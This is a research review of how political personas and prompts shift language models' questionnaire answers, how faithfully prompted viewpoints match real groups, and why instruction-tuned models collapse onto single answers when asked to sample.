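*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, written mostly by researchers at the University of Zagreb, tested much fuller instructions. Its 12 personas cover four directions (economic left, economic right, social libertarian and social authoritarian) at three strengths. The hardline economic leftist, for instance, regards all wealth as structural theft. Seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, answered 70 questions as each persona and without a persona, ten times each. This gave 63,700 answers (7 × 13 × 70 × 10) on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

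The choice of persona explained 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, which runs from progress to tradition. Average differences between the models explained 2.5% and 0.7%, respectively, and differences in how each model responded to each persona explained another 8% and 5%.

These percentages depend heavily on the personas the team chose. For example, if two models' defaults lie 5 points above and 5 points below the average, and one mild persona moves both models up 5 points while another moves both down 5 points, persona and model each explain half of the variance. If stronger personas move both models 20 points up or down instead, the persona's share rises to 20² / (20² + 5²), or 94%, although the difference between the models hasn't changed.

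The Zagreb team acknowledge that the persona's share is high partly because of the study's design. They argue that the design does not explain the models' small share, because a model that ignored its instructions would have raised it. That is a fair point about such a model, but in the example the models' share also falls, from 50% to 6%, just because the personas became stronger. The team cite an audit of 26 models by Sakhawat and colleagues that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questions. In that audit, the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variance.

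On a plane whose two axes each run from 0 to 100, the 12 personas moved the models by an average of 24 points (DeepSeek-Chat v3.1) to 33 points (Kimi K2). To check whether any long prompt would have this effect, the team gave DeepSeek a 228-word persona with no political content. It moved the model by only 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four hardline personas.

Some of this movement is a change from neutrality to a definite answer. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose "neutral" for 82% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for 6%. Qwen also had the second-largest average displacement. A model that is neutral by default may appear highly steerable because any persona makes it take a side.

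### Which directions are easier?

The hardline personas gave these averages across the seven models:

| Hardline persona | Displacement | Distance still to go |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Social libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Social authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

On the economic axis, the ranking reverses, as it did in the invented example. The models moved further for the right-wing persona but ended closer to the left-wing target. The Zagreb team attributes this to the models' starting points. Six of the seven began on the left and progressive side, so they had further to move to reach the right-wing target. The seventh, Grok 4.3, began slightly to the right of centre on economics.

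The displacement column includes movement on both axes of the plane, while the remaining-distance column measures distance along only one. If a right-wing economic persona also makes a model more traditional, its displacement increases but it gets no closer to the economic target.

The models' starting points don't explain the results on the society axis, because the authoritarian persona moved the models further than the libertarian persona did and also left them closer to its target. That axis is an imperfect test of libertarianism, since a libertarian needn't be progressive, but the same pattern appears on the questionnaire's government axis, which runs from authority (0) to liberty (100). The models started at about 56. The authoritarian persona lowered them to about 6, roughly 90% of the way to the authority end, while the libertarian persona raised them by 29 points, about two thirds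 of the way to the liberty end. The starting point of 56 is too close to the middle to explain this difference. Every persona moved the models in the requested direction, so the personas differed only in how far they moved them. The models themselves may respond unequally to the two positions, or the two persona texts may not have been equally extreme.

### When a stronger instruction does less

A more extreme economic-left persona often did not produce more extreme answers. Five of the seven models scored less left-wing on the economic axis with the hardline persona than with the version one step milder. Counting movement on both axes, three of the seven moved less with the hardline persona. This is saturation, the point past which a stronger instruction adds nothing or reverses the effect.

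Neutral answers don't explain this result, since the models chose "neutral" 1.9% of the time as the hardline leftist, compared with 38% by default. The Zagreb team suggest that training may limit extreme answers, but they treat the result as descriptive and leave other explanations open. The questionnaire itself may be responsible. A revolutionary who wants to abolish private ownership could reasonably reject a statement in favour of regulating companies more strictly and lose left-wing points for it, so a more faithful imitation could get a lower score.

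Stronger personas also made the models' answers shift in more similar ways. For each pair of models, the team correlated the changes in their answers across questions. Under the authoritarian personas, the average correlation rose from 0.46 at the mildest strength to 0.79 at the strongest. One possible reason is that a detailed, uncompromising persona largely determines the answers, which raises the objection that the prompt, rather than the model, supplies the view.

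### Combinations that models rarely reach

In the main study, models that moved left on economics also tended to be progressive, and models that moved right tended to be traditional. Few answers showed the opposite pairings. Each of the 12 personas had specified a position on only one axis, so the Zagreb team wrote four more that specified both, including the Faithful Distributist (left and traditional) and the Open-Market Modernist (right and progressive).

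All seven models still came closer to the two familiar combinations than to the unusual ones, by 6 to 13 points on average. The area between a model's four average positions covered 33% of the plane for Grok 4.3, 13% for Gemini, and 11% for both Claude and DeepSeek. These areas are lower bounds, since four personas can't show the full range of answers a model could give.

Another four personas combined an economic position with one on government. They didn't mention progress or tradition, but every model moved on that axis too, with a gap of 32 to 62 points between its most progressive and most traditional scores. The authoritarian right-wing persona moved all seven models to the traditional side. The models may have learned that these views usually go together, or the questionnaire may link them, because individual questions count towards more than one axis. Separating these explanations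 would require a different questionnaire.

*Navigating the digital spectrum*, an audit from September 2026, found a similar gap with the Political Compass Test. It covered eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, each with 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format per persona. For every question, the researchers checked whether the model's most probable answer pointed towards the persona's side, where guessing would give 50%. As an authoritarian left-winger, the models gave left-wing answers to 74% of the economic questions but authoritarian answers to only 48% of the social ones. (These averages exclude the smallest model, which was at chance throughout.)

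Refusals don't explain this, since a text search found them in only 0.04% of the models' written explanations on the social questions. In one example, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. In another, it rejected "an eye for an eye" and wrote about rehabilitation and the social causes of crime. The model was applying the "left" half of the persona to questions meant to measure the "authoritarian" half. Some of this may be a flaw in the test, since a socialist with authoritarian views on the state could also reject racial hierarchy.

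Larger models can apparently reach the authoritarian left. In the Zagreb team's government test, GPT-5, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max each ended up in all four quarters of the plane when instructed to. That test used personas of 200 to 220 words and a different questionnaire, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone.

### Two-word labels and model size

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* provides evidence on the very short instructions that had so little effect in Bianchi and colleagues' study. The researchers first had seven open models take the Political Compass Test with each of the 200,000 persona descriptions, such as a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. The answers of the models with 7 to 8 billion weights covered 14% to 35% of the compass, while those of the models with 70 billion or more covered 37% to 49%.

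The large models had broader coverage, but their personas were on average 1.28 to 1.45 points from the centre of the model's own answers, compared with 1.57 in Mistral-7B and 1.52 in Llama-3.1-8B. The additional coverage must come from a minority of personas at the edges.

The researchers then added either "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description. The table gives the average shift on the test's two axes, which both run from −10 to 10. Positive numbers are shifts to the economic right or towards authority.

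| Model | Right-authoritarian: economic | Right-authoritarian: social | Left-libertarian: economic | Left-libertarian: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr-7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
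| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

All the large models moved in the requested direction on both axes, and the right-authoritarian label moved them by 4.7 to 7.2 points. The left-libertarian label moved them less, as expected for models that start in that quarter of the compass. Rewording the test had a much smaller effect than the right-authoritarian label, shifting Llama-3.3-70B's average by about half a point on each axis.

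Three of the four small models moved to the economic right when the label included "left". They may have reacted to the word "libertarian", which American writers often associate with free markets. The experiment didn't test "left" alone, so it can't confirm this. It does show that a short label can fail because the model misreads it, even if the model doesn't resist the view.

### Why the results differ

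The results conflict most for Llama-3.3-70B. In the label experiment, its average answers under the two labels differed by 6.1 points on the economic axis and 8.8 on the social axis, out of a possible 20. In the final experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, a version of the same model hardly moved in English, even with nine answered examples. The label experiment used four answer options and labels that named both axes, while Bianchi and colleagues used yes/no answers and inverted half of the questions. Nobody has run both procedures on one copy of the model, so it is unclear which difference matters.

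The length of the instruction is one possible explanation, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested it by comparing bare labels with longer descriptions. The longer descriptions generally moved the larger models further towards the economic extremes, but made no difference in models with fewer than 8 billion weights. Detail can't be the whole explanation, since the topic lists that Bianchi and colleagues put in their system prompts added plenty of it but had little effect.

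Models also can't be ignoring system prompts in general, because the Zagreb team put all their personas there. An answered example may be a stronger cue than a description, or a recent message a stronger cue than a standing instruction. Testing this would require placing the same examples in both the system prompt and a recent message, which none of these studies did.

The evidence on model size is better. Within the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, larger models generally separated the personas more clearly. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis by default, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. Gemma 3 1B stayed near zero with every persona. But developers may also train small and large models differently, and these studies can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

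There has been much less testing of whether newer models are easier to move. Bianchi and colleagues compared old and new models, but these also differed in developer, size and training. The closest to a clean comparison is between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, where the newer release was no easier to move overall. It covered slightly less of the compass (46% against 49%), and the labels moved both models by similar amounts. One comparison between neighbouring releases is weak evidence about how models from 2023 and 2026 differ.

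### What forced choice does to the answers

All of these studies mainly had models pick from a fixed list of answers, which could exaggerate how far a political instruction moves their answers. Suppose a model given a conservative persona would write three balanced paragraphs about a tax cut, leaning very slightly towards it. On a questionnaire, that slight lean becomes "agree", the same answer an enthusiastic supporter might give.

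The test format alone can also produce a political score. *Navigating the digital spectrum* calculates that a model which always picks the first option on the Political Compass Test, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 points towards authority on the social axis. To correct for this, the researchers reversed the order of the options and of their letters, and averaged the results. In earlier studies without such a control, part of a model's score may come from the format.

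In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) studied models' default political positions and compared free-text answers with fixed-choice ones. They gave 11 older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 89 political statements with 30 variations of the prompt. Most prompts let the models answer freely, and a separate classifier labelled the replies as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The team also reversed each statement's political meaning, because a model that agrees with both versions hasn't taken a side. They found that restricting the answers made the models' output unpredictable and that the Political Compass Test exaggerated the bias of some models, such as GPT-3.5.

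Faulborn and colleagues had to discard about a third of the free-text replies because the classifier's confidence was too low. Their study also included no political instructions, so it can't show whether free text would reduce the effect of a persona.

The September audit came closer to testing this. Models wrote an answer first and then chose the option that matched it. Models given no persona scored 0.65 points lower on the economic axis and 0.72 lower on the social axis than when they chose directly, but both differences were within the margin of error. When Qwen models also used their reasoning mode, the differences grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. Only 12 prompt combinations per model matched exactly between the two formats, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

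The Zagreb team tested a narrower concern, that forcing models to choose an answer hides refusals. They told DeepSeek that it could refuse any question, and it refused 5 out of 420. This makes hidden refusals an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek's results. The test doesn't rule them out for the other six models, and it didn't measure how strongly any of the models would have argued for their answers.

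### The 2025 edits to Grok's system prompt

Companies also change political instructions in live products. In May 2025, xAI began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot, Grok, after an unauthorised edit had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In early July, xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed the instruction within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler.

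The New York Times examined the changes later that year in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, using 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, and left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. A single left–right score would have missed much of this. The episode is weaker evidence about prompts than a controlled experiment, because xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, that week, and blamed the antisemitic posts on a change to the code around the model.

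## Does a prompted viewpoint match the people who hold it?

The Zagreb team's persona paragraphs moved seven commercial models far towards the end of a questionnaire's scale, where few real people would score. Researchers need data from conservatives to find out whether a model that answers "as a conservative" resembles them. They can use opinion polls for multiple-choice questions, and some teams have collected written answers from the public or used politicians' records in Congress.

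### Scoring models against opinion polls

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a test of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The questions range from gun rights to personal relationships. Pew also records respondents' age, income, religion and politics, so the team could calculate how each of 60 demographic groups had answered. They put the same questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer.

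Like Miehling and colleagues, they used the Wasserstein distance W, which takes the order of the answers into account. With N answers one step apart, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for a question is

agreement = 1 − W(model, group) / (N − 1)

and a model's overall score is the average across questions. A score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical. Refusals have no place on the scale, so the team compared them separately.

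This score rewards a model for matching the spread of opinion as well as the majority view. Suppose 60% of a group answer "yes" to a question and 40% answer "no". A model that always answers "yes" scores 0.6, while one that splits its probability evenly scores 0.9, even if it has no information about the group. This may be why ada, a small base model, had the highest score for each of the five ideological groups, from very conservative to very liberal. Its scores were all between 0.79 and 0.82.

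Without any instruction, every model was further from the general public's opinions than the least typical of the 60 groups was. On most topics, the models' answers were about as close to the public's as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change are to each other. The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models leaned towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy respondents. The most recent of these models, text-davinci-003, scored 0.72 for agreement with liberals and 0.66 for agreement with the very conservative.

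The team then prompted the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups would. They stated the group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, and as an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question, they kept whichever version matched the group best. This favours the models, since a user wouldn't know in advance which version to choose. Even so, most models came only somewhat closer to the group named in the prompt. The improvement was usually similar for every group, so the groups that a model had matched worst tended to remain the worst matched.

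Text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer to most questions. Santurkar and colleagues compared its answers with a sharpened version of each group's answers, in which the most popular answer gets nearly all the probability. On contentious topics, the model's default answers were close to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. They reflected the majority view in these groups but not the disagreement within them.

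### Groups that vary too little

OpenAI's next models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, had the same weakness in written answers. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from these two models and two open models with answers from 3,200 people. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. People and models wrote about what it is like to belong to each group and about political issues such as healthcare, immigration and abortion. For each question, the team collected 100 answers per identity from each source.

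The two OpenAI models got the groups' average political position about right. Wang and colleagues found little sign that they portrayed the groups as more liberal than their real members. But all four models' answers varied less than people's on every question, by nearly all of the four measures used. In 100 answers, the OpenAI models tended to cover only three of the five positions on a rating scale. That comparison is flawed because people rated their own answers, while GPT-3.5 rated the models'. The other three measures avoid this problem by comparing the texts directly, and they mostly gave the same result.

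For example, the models often described being non-binary as a uniform struggle to have one's pronouns respected. One human participant identified as transmasculine and used both "he" and "they", a complication missing from the models' answers.

Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to the training objective, which they say rewards a model for producing the more likely answer. This explanation is doubtful for pre-training. If 60% of writers say "yes" and 40% say "no", a model minimises its prediction error by giving the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and sampling at temperature 1 would then reproduce the split. The flattening is well documented, but something else must be at least partly responsible, such as post-training or how the model processes the prompt. One of the open models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on example answers with the moralising removed, and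 its answers were flat too. This is evidence against safety training being the only cause, though this model had also been through post-training.

Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4's answers matched people's in the variety of words and phrases, but only because the text had become incoherent. The answers still fell short on the other three measures.

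Fiction may be an extreme case. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, using prompts that varied the author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. GPT-3.5-Turbo's stories seemed to change little with the author, and characters named Amara, Rachel and Mary appeared repeatedly. Hamilton read the stories and analysed their topics automatically, but did not compare them with stories written by people.

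### Measuring caricature

A model can also exaggerate a persona. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define a caricature as output that is recognisable as the persona and exaggerates the persona's typical features at the expense of the topic. They tested GPT-4 with 15 personas, including "conservative" and "liberal", and generated 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic.

To test recognisability, they trained a classifier to tell a persona's texts from those of an unspecified "person". To measure exaggeration, they defined a direction running from texts by an unspecified person on the topic to texts by the persona with no set topic. If s is the similarity of the tested texts to this direction, the score is

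exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

where s_topic and s_persona are the similarities of the two reference sets. For instance, if s is 0.3, s_topic is 0.1 and s_persona is 0.6, the exaggeration is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. A score of 0 means that the texts read like anyone's comments on health, say, and a score of 1 means that they read like a conservative talking about being conservative.

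"Conservative" was among the five most exaggerated personas in both online forum comments and interview answers. In the forum, broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships produced the most exaggeration, and specific questions produced much less, plausibly because a topic like "health" gives the model little to respond to except the persona, while a question about a particular policy gives it something to answer. A user is therefore likely to get a more realistic portrayal of a conservative by asking about something specific.

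This method is weak because it compares GPT-4 only with itself. A real conservative might also bring politics into a post about health more often than the average person, and the score would count that as exaggeration. The score can also miss stereotypes. It was low for the "woman" persona, even though one comment GPT-4 wrote for that persona without a set topic was an enthusiastic review of a vacuum cleaner.

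### Liberals who want more military spending

Caricatures leave out the many people with mixed views. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) found in Pew data that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. They call a persona incongruous if belonging to one of its groups makes a person less likely to hold its stated view, as with a liberal who supports higher military spending.

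Liu and colleagues chose 60 views on which Pew's respondents divided sharply by politics, race or gender. They asked seven models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-Chat, to write statements supporting each view under three conditions: as someone from the group that usually holds it, as someone from the opposite group, and with no group named. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the requested view or its opposite. It agreed closely with human raters on a sample of 1,200 statements. The table shows the share of statements that supported the requested view.

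| Subject of the view | No group named | Usual group | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The gap between the last two columns averages 9.7 percentage points and is largest for politics. The first column helps to explain the gap, since it shows that the models could express the view and usually did when the prompt named no group. Adding the unexpected political label lowered their success by about 16 points, even though the prompt still stated the view. The models apparently associated the label with a set of opinions that sometimes overrode the instruction.

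GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the prompted viewpoint most reliably, but its score still fell from 100% to 83.5% on political views. Its statements were also by far the least varied, so a model can do well on this test by repeating one safe version of a view. The judge had no neutral option, so some apparent reversals may have been hedged statements.

Liu and colleagues also asked the models the original survey questions and compared each model's answers with how reliably it later argued for each side. Models argued more reliably for the side they had chosen in the survey only 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. A model's multiple-choice answers are evidently a poor guide to what it can write on request.

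These models are from 2023. The Zagreb team's 2026 results on left-wing traditionalists and right-wing progressives suggest that newer models also do worse on unusual combinations of views, although that study had no survey data on people who hold them.

### Changes nobody asked for

A single score can hide changes the user didn't ask for. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a request as an arrow from the original text to the desired one and split the model's error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the arrow, divided by the distance requested. Orthogonality, which measures side effects, is the error at right angles to the arrow, divided by the distance the model moved the text.

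Suppose a user wants a model to move 4 points to the economic right without changing its social views, and the model moves 3 points to the right and 3 points towards authoritarianism. It moved 1 point less to the right than requested, so miscalibration is 1 / 4 = 0.25. It moved √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points in total, of which the unrequested social shift was 3 points, so the side-effect score is 3 / 4.2 ≈ 0.71.

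Chang and colleagues applied this to rewriting texts instead of politics. They measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, which simple formulas can calculate without a judge. Each of 2,048 requests asked for changes in three of the four. Llama-3.3-70B, the model with the smallest side effects, had a median side-effect score of 0.718, so the unwanted movement was typically about as large as the wanted movement. Unwanted movement includes changes to the feature that the user didn't mention and changes to the three requested features in the wrong proportions.

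Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 in the 70B version, but side effects remained large. More elaborate prompts, including ones that told the model to change nothing else, didn't solve the problem. Generating many versions and keeping the best one reduced the error, so the models could write texts closer to the request but didn't do so reliably.

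A prompt about one political issue should sometimes shift a model's views on another. If people with right-wing economic views are also more traditional on average, a model that imitates them should become more traditional too, and only survey data can show by how much. The Zagreb team's economic and government personas didn't mention tradition but still shifted models' views on it. Without survey data, we can't tell whether that shift was too large. The error is clearer in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the prompt stated the unusual view and the model contradicted it.

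### Can a prompt separate neighbouring positions?

Telling left from right is fairly easy. In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?* (ICWSM 2025), Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos divided American politics into five positions: progressive left, left wing, centre, right wing and conservative right. They assigned 447 politicians to these positions according to whose bills they had co-sponsored. Using the politicians' statements and other political texts, they fine-tuned separate copies of three small models (Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B) for each position. They compared these copies with the original models, which were given only a prompt naming the position.

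Fine-tuning separated distant positions much better than prompting did. On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, the gap between the progressive left and the centre was 2.4 points with prompts and 7.4 with fine-tuning. Neighbouring positions stayed close together with both methods. The gap between the progressive left and the left wing was 0.7 points with prompts and 1.0 with fine-tuning, and the gap between the two right-wing positions was 0.4 with prompts and 1.9 with fine-tuning. None of these four gaps was statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that fine-tuning teaches a model to distinguish neighbouring positions.

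A second test compared the models with real members of Congress. The models decided whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills, and Paschalides and colleagues calculated their ideology scores as they would for politicians. The prompts named moderate positions but produced more extreme ones. All three models scored further left than at least 98% of left-wing members when the prompt said "left wing", and further right than at least 98% of right-wing members when it said "right wing".

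The labels may explain part of the mismatch. The study uses "left wing" for politicians who pursue progressive goals gradually, but in ordinary English the phrase can suggest someone more radical. A model that followed ordinary usage would express views further left than those politicians hold, even if it could imitate a moderate Democrat accurately.

Fine-tuning reduced the average gap between the models' scores and those of the real groups from 1.3 to 1.0 standard deviations across the 15 combinations of model and position. But the number of matches, which the study defined as scores within one standard deviation of the group's average, stayed at 7 out of 15. In Llama-3, the two left-leaning positions ended up almost identical, at 0.26 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' input also included the party of each bill's sponsor, so they could have scored reasonably well by following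 party lines.

Fine-tuning gives a model information about a position as well as an instruction to express it. Where fine-tuning works better than a prompt, the original model may have lacked that information, or it may have had it but needed a clearer description of the position than a two-word label.

### A new tone with the same argument

Telling a model to be more conservative can change the vocabulary and emphasis of its answer without changing what it recommends. Suppose an assistant supports a small rise in the top rate of income tax because it would pay for better public services. After the instruction, it might still support the rise but argue that hard-working families expect the government to balance its books, and that a small rise at the top is the responsible way to do it. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues steered Llama-2's activations in opposite directions, it supported a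 nuclear energy law both times and changed only its reasons.

In the tax example, a classifier that looks for political vocabulary would record a large shift, while a judge who asked which policy the text supports would record none. Researchers therefore need to score position and wording separately.

Liu and colleagues came close to doing this. They took only statements that supported the requested view and removed phrases such as "As a politically conservative individual". They then trained a classifier to tell statements written with a group label from those written without one. It was right 62% of the time for usual combinations and 66% for unusual ones, where guessing would give 50% if both sets were the same size. The label changed the text somewhat even when the position stayed the same, but the classifier can't show whether the difference lay in tone or in the reasons given. This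 matters because a conservative who supports a path to citizenship to help employers is making a different argument from a liberal who supports it for the sake of fairness.

Wang and colleagues give examples in which prompting a model with an identity changes its answers in mostly superficial ways. In replies to a friend's social media post, GPT-4 used "Hey girl!" when writing as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when writing as a White man. When it wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border, which has little to do with immigration policy.

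### Do people imitate others any better?

People also simplify when they speak for others. Cheng and colleagues point to psychological research on the out-group homogeneity effect, people's tendency to see groups they don't belong to as more uniform than they are. A defender of the models could argue that a model prompted as a conservative should be compared with a liberal trying to write as a conservative.

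Wang and colleagues collected a baseline of this kind by asking people to answer as members of a group they didn't belong to, such as White people writing as Black people. They then used six measures to test whether four models' answers were closer to these imitations or to the answers of real members. When the questions were about what it is like to belong to the group, the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When the questions were about political issues, they were significantly closer to the imitations in 15 of 48 comparisons for White people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for non-binary people.

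For these groups, the models often wrote like outsiders. Wang and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training text, because people outside a group often write the passages that name it. They also tested replacing labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. The answers for Black men and women often moved closer to those of real members, with some exceptions. A name doesn't describe anyone's opinions, so the models had probably already learned enough to imitate these groups better than they did when given only the label.

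In another comparison, however, Wang and colleagues found that the models exaggerated the differences between groups even more than the human imitators did. They didn't compare the variety of the models' answers with that of the imitators' answers, so their study doesn't show whether people would make a group's members seem as alike as the models do. Such a test would need care, because a hundred imitators differ from one another in ways that a hundred answers from one model may not. No one in the study imitated a political group, so it provides no direct evidence of how well liberals and conservatives would imitate each other.

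## Why can a model describe a spread of answers that it does not produce?

A model that gives a hundred similar answers may lack information about how people differ, or it may have that information and not use it when it answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found a simple case of the second. They told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and asked for one answer per call. In 200 calls at temperature 1, GPT-4o answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30% in a single call.

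### The same answer in 200 calls

The model has no record of its other calls, so it can't count its earlier answers and answer B when one is due. To answer A 70% of the time, it has to give A a probability of 0.7 in every call. The program that chooses the token then picks at random according to the model's probabilities.

The instruction did affect GPT-4o's answers. When Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages, the model answered B in all 200 calls. When they asked for 1 half the time and 5 half the time, but never 2, 3 or 4, it avoided the middle numbers but always answered 1 instead of splitting its answers evenly.

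The problem also appeared when the prompt contained no percentages. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. Researchers call this mode collapse, which means that a model's output concentrates on one or a few answers even though many are valid.

### Why a higher temperature does not repair it

Raising the temperature makes a model's probabilities more even, so it seems the obvious remedy. Whether it works depends on the gap between the raw scores, or logits, of the two answers. If g is the gap and T the temperature, the ratio of their probabilities is

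p(A) / p(B) = exp(g / T)

The gap g is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. In the 70/30 test, it was 14.75 nats with the instruction and 6.5 without it, so stating the split made the model more certain of A.

Take a gap of 14 nats. At a temperature of 1, the ratio is exp(14), or about 1.2 million, so the model would answer B about once in 1.2 million calls. OpenAI's maximum temperature is 2. That lowers the ratio to exp(7), or about 1,100, and B would still appear in fewer than 0.1% of calls. A 70/30 split needs a ratio of 7/3, and so

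14 / T = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847, which gives T ≈ 16.5

The measured gap of 14.75 nats would need a temperature of about 17.4.

Such a temperature would ruin the output even if OpenAI allowed it, because temperature applies to every token in the model's vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 other tokens each score 30 nats below A. At a temperature of 1, they practically never appear. At 16.5, each is about a sixth as likely as A, and there are so many of them that the model would give a valid answer less than once in 10,000 calls.

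A researcher with access to the scores could adjust only the valid answers' scores, but would need a different temperature for each distribution. Jang and colleagues calculate that a distribution with five unequal probabilities would need a temperature of at least 56. For the even split between 1 and 5, where the gap g was 9.21 nats, no finite temperature T would make the two probabilities equal, because that requires g / T to be zero.

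### Ten ways of asking

Jang and colleagues next tried ten prompts on five distributions: an even spread over the numbers 1 to 5, a fair coin, the 70/30 split and two uneven spreads over five options. Eight prompts asked for one answer per call, and two asked for the whole distribution at once. The table shows the average total variation distance from the requested distribution.

| Prompt | Error |
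|---|---|
| Plain request for one answer | 0.52 |
| Report on the model's earlier answers and how far off they were | 0.47 |
| Apology from the user for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| Report on the earlier answers of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Warning about mode collapse, with a request to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Twenty example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
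| Written sampling procedure with a random number | 0.48 |
| List of 20 answers in one reply | 0.03 |
| Probabilities as numbers | 0.03 |

A model that always gave the most likely answer would have an average error of 0.54 on these distributions, so the plain request did hardly better than complete collapse. A few prompts each helped with one distribution. Silent reasoning reduced the error on the fair coin to 0.11, and the warning about mode collapse reduced the error on the 70/30 split to 0.125. But the same warning increased the error on one of the five-option distributions from 0.60 to 0.78.

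The written procedure told the model to choose a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly in every call on the 70/30 split, but its "random" numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

The successful list of 20 answers was not randomly drawn either. When Jang and colleagues compared ten such lists for the same distribution, the answers came in almost the same order each time. For the fair coin, the model tended to alternate heads and tails. It was able to build a pattern with the right proportions because its earlier answers were visible in the same reply. When the list had only one answer, the original failure returned.

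### Is describing simply the easier task?

To describe a 70/30 split, a model only has to write down two numbers, whereas to sample from it, the model has to make its own token probabilities match those numbers. The comparison may therefore seem unfair. Jang and colleagues agree that describing is easier for current models, but argue that the difference matters because researchers who use models to simulate people rely on sampling.

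Jang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models in three families with 7 to 8 billion weights, and the base models made smaller errors on the harder task. This suggests that the task is not simply beyond such models. The average error was 0.19 in the base version of Llama-3.1 and 0.34 in the instruction-tuned version. It rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5.

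They also tested OLMo-2, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, and a version of Qwen2.5 that had received trillions of additional tokens of ordinary pre-training but no training on instructions.

| Model | Training so far | Error |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | Pre-training only | 0.236 |
| OLMo-2 | + fine-tuning on example answers | 0.321 |
| OLMo-2 | + direct preference optimisation | 0.411 |
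| OLMo-2 | + reinforcement learning on answers a program can check | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5 | Pre-training only | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | More pre-training | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | Post-training | 0.540 |

The error grew at every stage of post-training in OLMo-2, while more pre-training did not increase it in Qwen2.5. Each OLMo-2 stage builds on the one before, so the table can't show how much a stage would increase the error by itself. One likely reason for the increase is that post-training methods reward a single good answer rather than a good spread of answers, which the next section covers.

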